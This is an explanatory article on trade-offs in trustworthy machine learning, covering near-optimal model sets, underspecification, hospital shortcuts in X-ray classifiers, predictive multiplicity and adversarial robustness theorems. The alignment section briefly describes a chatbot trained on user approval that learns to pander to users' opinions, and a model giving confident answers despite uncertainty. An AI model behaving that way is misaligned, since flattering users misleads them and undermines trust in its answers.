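# Trade-offs between accuracy and stability, auditability and alignment in trustworthy machine learning

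## What do accuracy, stability, auditability and alignment mean, and what is a trade-off between them?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such programs to score loan applications, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and many companies now answer customers through chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Developers have mostly built and ranked these systems by accuracy, meaning how often they are right. People who depend on a system usually also want its answers to stay consistent when someone rewords a question or the vendor ships an update, want somebody other than the vendor to be able to check it, and want it to do what they meant. Researchers in trustworthy machine learning try to build systems with these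 further properties, and a recurring worry in the field is that gaining any of them requires giving up some accuracy.

### From examples to an accuracy figure

A model is a rule that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a guess at something unknown, called the label. For a lender, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the label is whether the applicant will repay. Training means searching a large set of possible models for a good one, so the developer needs a measure of how bad a guess is, called the loss. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Developers often train with smoother losses, such as cross-entropy, which grows steeply when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

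Ideally the lender would minimise the expected loss over all the applicants it will ever see, but nobody can compute that number in advance. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, describe the usual way round the problem, which is to average the loss over past cases with known outcomes and pick the model with the lowest average:

average loss of model h = (1/m) × (loss of h on case 1 + … + loss of h on case m)

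Here m is the number of past cases. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. If the loss counts errors, a model that gets 900 of 10,000 past loans wrong has an average loss of 0.09.

A model can look better on its training cases than it really is, because a flexible model fits the accidents of those cases along with the real patterns. Developers therefore hold some cases back and test on those. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, define accuracy in its simplest form as the share of correct classifications, typically on such held-out data. The figure applies to the conditions the test data came from. A model that is right about 91 per cent of last year's applicants in one city may do much worse in another city, or after a recession. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, the US standards agency NIST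 therefore asks developers to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

### Stability and its three parts

Stability is how little a system's results change when something that should not matter changes. The change may be in the input, the run or the version, and it helps to distinguish these.

Robustness concerns how a system handles changes in its inputs and operating conditions. For example, a customer who types "end my plan" should get the same service as one who types "cancel my subscription". This example comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as databases and web browsers. The paper scores robustness to wording by dividing an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals, and caps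 the result at 1. An agent that completes 80 tasks in 100 as first worded and 60 after rewording scores 0.75. The paper leaves out deliberate attacks, but some other writers include them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a robust system also keeps behaving as intended on inputs designed to make it fail.

Consistency concerns repeated attempts at the same task under the same conditions. A travel agent program asked to book the same trip ten times may succeed on seven. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Ten successes in ten give a score of 1, as do ten failures, while five successes give 0, the least predictable result. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, and in this sense the researchers call reliability independent of raw capability.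 That independence is limited near the top of the scale, since an agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of all attempts cannot score below about 0.96. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds a stricter demand, that repeated runs should also follow a similar path to the result, which matters to anyone who has to check the work afterwards, even when every run succeeds.

The remaining part of stability is steadiness across versions. This month's model may refuse an applicant whom last month's approved, though her finances have not changed. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) measures this by predictive churn, the share of cases on which the old and new models disagree. It gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent. If the new model keeps every right answer of the old one and adds some, the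 two differ on 1 per cent of cases. With the same accuracy figures, they differ on 19 per cent if they never err on the same case, because the old model's errors (10 per cent of cases) and the new one's (9 per cent) then add up.

### Auditability and alignment

Auditability is how far someone other than the developer can establish what a system does, why, and whether it meets a requirement. For example, if a rejected loan applicant complains, a regulator may want to know which version of the model scored her, on what data, and whether it complied with lending law. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, say that documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and the model's attributes make it possible to answer such questions. They distinguish auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it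 decides), though both help an auditor.

Interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a model computes its output, is likewise only one part of auditability. If a bank keeps a simple scoring rule secret, no outsider can audit it. An outsider with access to a huge network may still be able to audit it with well-designed tests, even if nobody can follow its computation.

Alignment is the least precisely defined of the four terms. Some definitions refer to an AI system's goals and values, but scientists have little idea what goals or values today's systems have, if any. Much current research therefore defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its example of a failure is a chatbot that is trained to say things users approve of and learns to pander to each user's opinions. Pandering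 wins approval, so the chatbot fails in this way even though its training succeeded by its own measure.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that "alignment" can refer to: a system reliably carries out the task people give it, its use does not worsen harmful trends in society, and a very capable future system does not pursue undesirable ends of its own. These ideals can conflict. Reducing a language model's tendency to make things up serves the first ideal and often the second, but a researcher worried about the third may object to making the system more capable without specific countermeasures.

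Whether alignment can conflict with accuracy depends on how alignment is defined. In Jha and colleagues' strict version of the first ideal, a system is misaligned wherever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Every mistake is then a misalignment, which makes a conflict between alignment and accuracy almost impossible by definition. For measuring such conflicts, it is more useful to define alignment as how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers, users and the people it affects want, including honesty about its uncertainty. A model can then score well on a test and still be misaligned, for instance by giving a confident answer when it is uncertain.

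### A trade-off as a restriction on choice

The philosopher Fazelpour (2024) explains what a trade-off is in *Disciplining Deliberation*. He applies his account to fairness and interpretability, but it works for any requirement that each model either meets or fails. Of all the models that training could return, one has the lowest loss. The near-optimal set contains every model whose loss is at most a chosen tolerance, ε, above that minimum. Many papers call it the Rashomon set, after a film that shows one killing from four viewpoints. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the film's title for the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

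Next impose a requirement, say that a model must be readable. The permitted models form a subset of the original set, and it follows that

lowest loss among permitted models ≥ lowest loss among all models

This holds because the best permitted model was already available before anyone imposed the requirement. The result is weak because the two sides may be equal. Enforcing the requirement lowers accuracy by more than the tolerance only if no permitted model is near-optimal, which depends on how much near-optimal models differ in other respects.

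An invented example shows the arithmetic. A lender has trained four models and tested them on the same applicants.

| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Decisions changed on retraining (per cent) | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0 | 12 | No |
| B | 90.7 | 4 | No |
| C | 88.0 | 3 | No |
| D | 89.0 | 9 | Yes |

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the near-optimal set contains A and B. If the lender requires that retraining change at most 5 per cent of decisions, B and C qualify, and the lender chooses B because it is also near-optimal. B is 0.3 points less accurate than A, so among 10,000 applicants it makes 30 more wrong decisions, but 800 fewer decisions flip at the next retraining. If the lender requires readability instead, only D qualifies. D is outside the near-optimal set and is 2 points less accurate than A, which means 200 more wrong decisions. If the lender requires both,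 no model qualifies, and the lender must relax a requirement or train a new model.

Whether there is a trade-off depends on the tolerance chosen. With a tolerance of two points, D would count as near-optimal, so readability would be available within tolerance. If the tolerance were 0.2 points, B would no longer qualify, and stability would appear to require a real loss of accuracy. Anyone who reports "no trade-off" has chosen a tolerance, knowingly or not. Sampling error offers some guidance on what to choose. An accuracy of 91 per cent measured on 10,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a lender with a test set of that size has little reason to worry about the gap between A and B.

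The inequality compares the best model in each set, so it may not hold between the trained models a lender applies to new cases. A lender chooses whichever model did best on a limited sample of past loans, and can never be sure that it is the best in the set. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) split a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a worse model because data are limited. A requirement can never lower approximation error, but it may well lower estimation error, since a smaller set offers fewer chances to fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose the best model in the full set has an error of 8 per cent and training adds 4 points, while the best model in the readable subset has an error of 9 per cent and training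 adds 1. The trained readable model then has an error of 10 per cent on new applicants, compared with 12 per cent for the model from the full set. With plentiful data, estimation error shrinks towards zero in both sets, leaving only the gap that the inequality describes.

### Conflicts on the frontier and slack below it

A yes-or-no requirement is too crude for a property that comes in degrees. Models can instead be compared on several criteria at once, keeping a model if every model that beats it on one criterion does worse on another. The models kept form the Pareto frontier. On accuracy and changed decisions, the lender's frontier consists of A, B and C. B dominates D because it is more accurate and changes fewer decisions, so D is not on the frontier. If readability is added as a third criterion, D returns to the frontier because it is the only readable model. Adding a criterion can bring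 models back and, ties aside, never removes one, so almost any model becomes defensible with a long enough list of criteria.

A lender that uses A and wants steadier decisions faces a conflict, because every steadier model on its list is less accurate. A lender that uses D and doesn't care about readability faces no conflict, because it can switch to B and gain both accuracy and stability. Much confusion about trade-offs comes from mixing up these two situations. The frontier also depends on which models are available. If the lender's engineers produced a readable model with 90.5 per cent accuracy, the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model would fall from 2 points to 0.5, which is within the tolerance, even though the meaning of readability would stay the same.

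Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, takes every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty, and gives examples of each harming the other. He says he looked specifically for harm, so his examples show that conflicts are common but not how many are unavoidable. The catalogue by Sanderson and colleagues also includes pairs that help each other and pairs whose relation depends on the circumstances. Even when a conflict is well measured, people still have to decide what to do about it. According to NIST, that decision depends on the values at play in each setting, while Fazelpour doubts that a conflict between model properties has to be a conflict between values.

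*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that requirements conflict because each means keeping behaviour the same under some kind of change, and the changes can be incompatible. Robustness means behaving the same across environments, fairness means behaving the same across protected groups, and accuracy alone favours any correlation that improves predictions on the available data. For example, when a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, age affects the prediction through laboratory results, which is legitimate, and through insurance type, which the paper treats as unfair. Forbidding predictions from varying with age at all lowers accuracy because it also discards the laboratory signal, while blocking only the insurance route keeps that signal. In the paper's simulation,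 a method that used the causal diagram performed best on fairness, privacy and explainability. However, it used the same diagram that had generated the data, which few hospitals would have. The paper presents the result as a stylised proof of concept and accepts that some tensions will remain. Auditability fits this account only in part, since an inspector's access to logs does not depend on how predictions respond to a change.

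## Why does maximising accuracy leave the other properties undetermined?

Models are usually trained and tested on data from the same source. If two models make equally few errors on that data, neither training nor testing can distinguish them, even if they behave very differently on other data, so which one the developer gets is a matter of chance. Selecting for accuracy can also favour the wrong model when a cue that predicts the answer in the collected data is missing or misleading after deployment.

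### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that rate. If β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. But the first predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 5 per cent. The forecast therefore depends on where the search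 for β and D happens to start.

To see how common it is for equally accurate neural networks to behave differently, researchers trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. They confirmed that the copies scored the same on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. If the data caused a defect in every model, all the copies should show it to a similar degree. If the copies differ widely, training did not determine the behaviour.

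Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones. A larger network trained on far more data was more accurate on every distortion reported. Its copies varied less in accuracy on pixelated images (a standard deviation of 0.8 points, against 2.4 for ResNet-50) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points, against 0.8).

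The language experiment used 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, trained to rate how similar two sentences are. Their ratings all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. A developer who wants a model that doesn't rely on gender stereotypes therefore can't use the accuracy test to tell the better versions from the worse ones.

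When underspecification is the cause, some of the equally accurate models already have more of the missing property. But finding them requires testing for that property, and choosing the best copy can only improve it so much. Accuracy on pixelated images averages 19.7 per cent across copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so even the best of 50 copies probably recognises only about a quarter of the images.

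### Cues that stop working outside the test data

Retraining with another seed helps little when a model can improve its accuracy on the data by relying on the wrong cue. Researchers call such cues shortcuts. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a shortcut in chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on new images from both and from a third system in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An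 AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The likely reason is that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. If you draw one sick and one healthy patient from the pooled data, the sick one usually comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, therefore achieves an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system from the image, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly because technicians place a metal marker in the corner. When the researchers scored the pneumonia network on one training hospital at a time, where recognising the hospital is no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at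 Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

They then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH, using samples of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate. When the two rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from those two hospital systems and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from the two systems but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures there are rough and it is uncertain whether performance fell. The improvement at Mount Sinai and NIH is clear, though, and it did not carry over to Indiana.

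In this case, a network that ignores the hospital will score lower on the pooled test, so the developer has to trade off accuracy on that test's particular mix of patients, which no new hospital will share.

Testing a model at another hospital is a good check, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt several published COVID-19 detectors, whose developers had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The models lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. When the left-right markers were swapped between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of disease moved with the markers. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts. For instance, networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from any hospital,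 which would improve their predictions wherever infection rates differ between men and women. The paper concludes that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease.

### How often equally accurate models disagree

Even without a change of hospital or a distorted image, models that tie on accuracy may treat the same person differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. As with an old and a new version of one model, the amount of disagreement depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 loan applicants right, and both are wrong about k of the same applicants. In a yes-or-no task they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Each is wrong alone about 100 − k applicants, so

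number of disagreements = (100 − k) + (100 − k) = 200 − 2k

If the models make identical errors, k is 100 and they never disagree. If their errors are statistically independent, k is about 10 and they disagree on 18 per cent of applicants. If they share no errors, k is 0 and they disagree on 200 applicants, or 20 per cent, the maximum possible when both models are 90 per cent accurate.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of disagreement within the near-optimal set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the best model with another model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the best one. Ambiguity can be much larger, because different models may contradict the best one about different people. In the paper's invented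 example, four models each get 75 of 100 cases right, and each is wrong about a different 25. Any two disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. For every case, some model contradicts the best one, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

The researchers then computed both measures for simple linear models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On COMPAS, a much-studied US dataset, the best model was wrong about a third of the time. Among models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17 per cent and ambiguity was 44 per cent. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. For predictions of violent crime, it was 72.9 per cent for African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent for white defendants.

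These figures come from an exhaustive search for models that would reverse somebody's prediction. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models to the same COMPAS data by a common method, discrepancy was 7 per cent and ambiguity was 10 per cent. The larger figures matter to a defendant who wants to know whether any good model could have decided otherwise, but the smaller ones are closer to what a developer would see in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly concludes that there may be very many good models whose predictions mostly overlap, in which case multiplicity may be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

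Higher accuracy limits how much models can disagree, since two models that are each 99 per cent accurate can differ on at most 2 per cent of cases. It is less clear whether actual disagreement also falls. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that it can rise when the accuracy comes from a more complex model, because a more intricate boundary between yes and no has more places where a small change in training could move it. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined medical neural networks of different sizes and found the reverse, with larger and more accurate networks giving fewer conflicting predictions. The two results are compatible, since added complexity may reduce errors by more than it increases variation between models, but a developer has to measure which effect is larger.

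Changing a language model's prompt, like changing the model itself, can alter individual answers while barely affecting accuracy. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the answer options reordered. On a medical test, Llama2-13B-Chat was right about 35 per cent of the time, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between forms, yet it changed its answer to about 60 per cent of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer to only 31 per cent. Accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish errors that change between forms, which may be guesses, from wrong answers that a model repeats consistently.

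These models are small by the standards of 2026 and found the medical questions hard, so their answers could easily differ between forms of the same question. The measure also counts a question if any two forms produce different answers, so the figure can rise but not fall as researchers try more forms. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to today's strongest systems, but the comparison between the two Llama models shows how little can be inferred about a model's stability from its accuracy score.

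### A refusal that another model would have reversed

Suppose a bank refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. The bank cannot defend the refusal by citing its model's accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this a crisis of justification. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. A housing authority may have good reasons to hold a lottery among equally needy families, but a bank whose decision depended on a random seed usually has no such reason, because it did not know it was making a choice.

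The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose argument Black and colleagues discuss, holds that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes a problem only when it excludes a person everywhere, as when all lenders use the same algorithm. If lenders use different models, one may accept an applicant whom another arbitrarily refused. This argument is reasonable for a market with many lenders, but it offers little help to a defendant, who faces only one court.

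The choice between similarly accurate models can change the explanation for a decision as well as the decision itself. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* compares a logistic regression that is 73.1 per cent accurate with another model that is 73.8 per cent accurate. Shuffling the figures for how much of their revolving credit applicants have used raises the first model's loss by 23 per cent and leaves the second's unchanged. An applicant whom both models refuse might be told that card debt was decisive or that it played no part, depending on which model the lender used. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in driving scenes. Its 100 models performed within 2 per cent of each other but disagreed significantly about which features explained a car's action. An auditor who explains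 one model therefore may not have learned why the outcome occurs in the world.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas also see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a developer can choose the fairest, most robust or most readable of the equally accurate models. Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that organisations that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit should therefore have a legal duty to search for a less discriminatory model.

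This argument is convincing for properties of the whole model, such as the approval rates of different groups, but it helps the refused individual less. On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie by choosing the model with the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and other groups, but 102 competing models still remained. Jain, Wang and colleagues, in *Allocation Multiplicity*, also doubt that sets of good models make decisions as fair as they seem to, partly because all the good models may rate some qualified people as risky, so switching between them changes nothing for those people. Developers could also abuse the freedom to choose. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes how a developer could train many plausible models and keep the one that favours a chosen person.

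When several models tie on accuracy, a developer can choose among them by a stated criterion, which gives a refused applicant at least a reason for the choice of model. If the models that meet this criterion still disagree about a person, Marx and colleagues suggest considering the favourable prediction, or not deploying a model at all. A developer can also combine several models and have them abstain, or pass the case to a person, when they conflict, though this misses every case that all of them get wrong. Each of these remedies requires the developer to measure disagreement person by person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that European law already requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific individuals, and that measuring multiplicity is a suitable way to do this.

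## Does a model that withstands altered inputs have to be less accurate?

Someone with access to an image classifier can often make a change to a photograph that no person would notice but that causes the classifier to mislabel it. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. They can make classifiers withstand such changes, but those classifiers usually mislabel more unaltered photographs. Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Proofs show that it is for some artificial tasks, but they rest on conditions that nobody has confirmed for real photographs.

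A robustness test must specify which changes to an image are allowed. The usual rule limits how much the brightness of each pixel may change, often to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed change. Robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, because leaving the image unaltered is also allowed. Testers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model, so their estimate is too high if a better attack exists.

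### A task on which the conflict is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. The first feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. There are also d weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1.

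Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51 per cent of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, which makes it much more accurate than the first feature.

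An adversary who can move every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06, can shift all the weak features the wrong way. This moves the centre of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. The first feature is always close to +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the adversary.

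No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against this adversary

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy (δ = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. If ordinary accuracy is 96 per cent, the cap rises to 76 per cent. At 95 per cent ordinary accuracy, the cap is also 95 per cent, which the first feature achieves.

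The proof relies on the shift making the weak features of a +1 case look exactly like those of an ordinary −1 case. If an input's first feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1, the right answer is −1 in ordinary data, where the weak features come from the −1 class, but +1 under attack, where they come from a shifted +1 case. A classifier that gets this input right under attack must therefore get it wrong in ordinary data. The first feature and the weak features disagree in 95 per cent of cases under attack but only 5 per cent of ordinary cases, so each percentage point of error on ordinary data allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

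The bound covers every possible classifier, so more data cannot help. But it applies only to this task, and only when the adversary can move each feature by at least 2η. Tsipras and colleagues tested the trade-off on real images using adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's loss and trains the model on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, training against changes of up to 8 brightness steps lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2 to 79.6 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 0 to 41.9 per cent. With a limit of 2 steps, ordinary accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, training against small changes did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy.

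Adversarial training may also have the unexpected benefit of making models easier for people to understand. The pixels that most affected the robust models' loss tended to follow edges and other visible features, whereas for ordinary models they looked like noise. The researchers call these experiments exploratory.

### Setting the balance during training

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

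robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of cases that the model gets right but that a permitted change would turn into mistakes. If a model misclassifies 120 of 1,000 images and permitted changes would make it misclassify another 300, its boundary error is 30 per cent and its robust error, which counts both groups, is 42 per cent.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. For each training image it minimises

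loss(prediction, label) + w × largest loss(prediction, prediction after a permitted change)

The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the model for changing its answer, whether or not the answer was right. The developer chooses the weight w, which the paper writes as 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed network design, changing w had the following effect.

| Weight w | Ordinary accuracy (per cent) | Robust accuracy (per cent) |
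|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As the weight on robustness rises, each added point of robust accuracy lowers ordinary accuracy by more. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

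The equation for robust error alone does not imply a trade-off, since a better model could reduce both parts at once. The table covers one method, one network and one training set, so its results may lie well below the true Pareto frontier. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6 per cent for a larger TRADES network under one standard attack, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a stronger set of attacks, lists the same network at 53.1 per cent.

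### Whether real photographs force the choice

In the artificial task, the two classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that classes of photographs do not overlap in this way. The researchers measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while the usual limit on changes to a pixel is 0.031. Classes in three other image collections were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

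They then prove that separation makes perfect robustness possible. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change.

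Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but the researchers measured distances only in finite collections. They acknowledge that their measurements therefore do not guarantee perfect accuracy on future images. Samples from the artificial task would also pass their distance test. With 10,000 weak features, two cases with opposite labels almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one feature, yet a shift of 0.06 is enough to defeat the most accurate classifiers. Wide gaps between sampled images therefore do not rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

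A simpler argument is that human vision is already an accurate and robust classifier, because people recognise photographs accurately and do not notice these changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some image benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile cues that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be accurate, but not that it can be as accurate as the best machine.

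Yang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that training is partly at fault. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8 per cent of its training images correctly but only 83.5 per cent of new ones. Under attack, the difference was 50 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on accidents of the training data. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES model's ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent, so the model had clearly been below the frontier. But an ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate, at 96.7 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 dropout closed little of the gap in ordinary accuracy between the two kinds of network.

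### How much of the loss comes from too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how training on altered copies of an image can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, even if every copy is correctly labelled. In its simplest example, with numbers filled in here, the true outcome is 4a + b, and the model has no data yet on a or b. The model uses the smallest weights that fit its data, so it gives both a weight of 0. It is then trained on one correct example in which a and b are both 1 and the outcome is 5. The smallest weights that fit are now 2.5 and 2.5. The error in the weight on a falls from 4 to 1.5, but the error in the weight on b rises from 1 to 1.5. If the variance of b is more than 11 times that of a, the model's predictions get worse on average.

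With enough data, the model would learn both weights correctly and the harm would disappear. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the accuracy lost through adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. On handwritten digits, however, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few examples, and that the benefit faded as they added more. The trend on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with unlimited data.

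Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training. They trained an ordinary model, used it to label 500,000 unlabelled images, and trained a robust model on these and the original images. With adversarial training, the extra images raised the robust model's ordinary accuracy from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent and its robust accuracy from 45.8 to 58.5 per cent. An ordinary model trained on the original images alone reached 95.2 per cent, so the extra images recovered more than half of the ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training. But an ordinary model that also used the extra images reached 96.4 per cent, 4.6 points above the robust model trained on the same data.

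The effect on ordinary accuracy also depends on the kind of change. In one experiment, training models to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts in position raised accuracy on the worst such change from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent. It also raised ordinary accuracy slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent. Robust self-training improved both figures further.

### Losses that more data cannot remove

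Later theorems help to separate losses caused by poor training from losses caused by the task. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a limit that applies to any classifier and any data:

ordinary error + robust error ≥ share of cases in which a permitted change can alter the model's answer

If permitted changes to an image can alter a model's answer, at least one of its answers is wrong. Suppose such changes can alter the answer on 40 per cent of images and the model's ordinary error is 5 per cent. Its robust error is then at least 35 per cent. A model can do well on both measures only if its answers are accurate and permitted changes rarely alter them. Robustness therefore requires some loss of accuracy if every near-optimal model has answers that change easily, just as any other requirement does if every near-optimal model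 violates it. The theorem does not establish whether this condition holds for real photographs.

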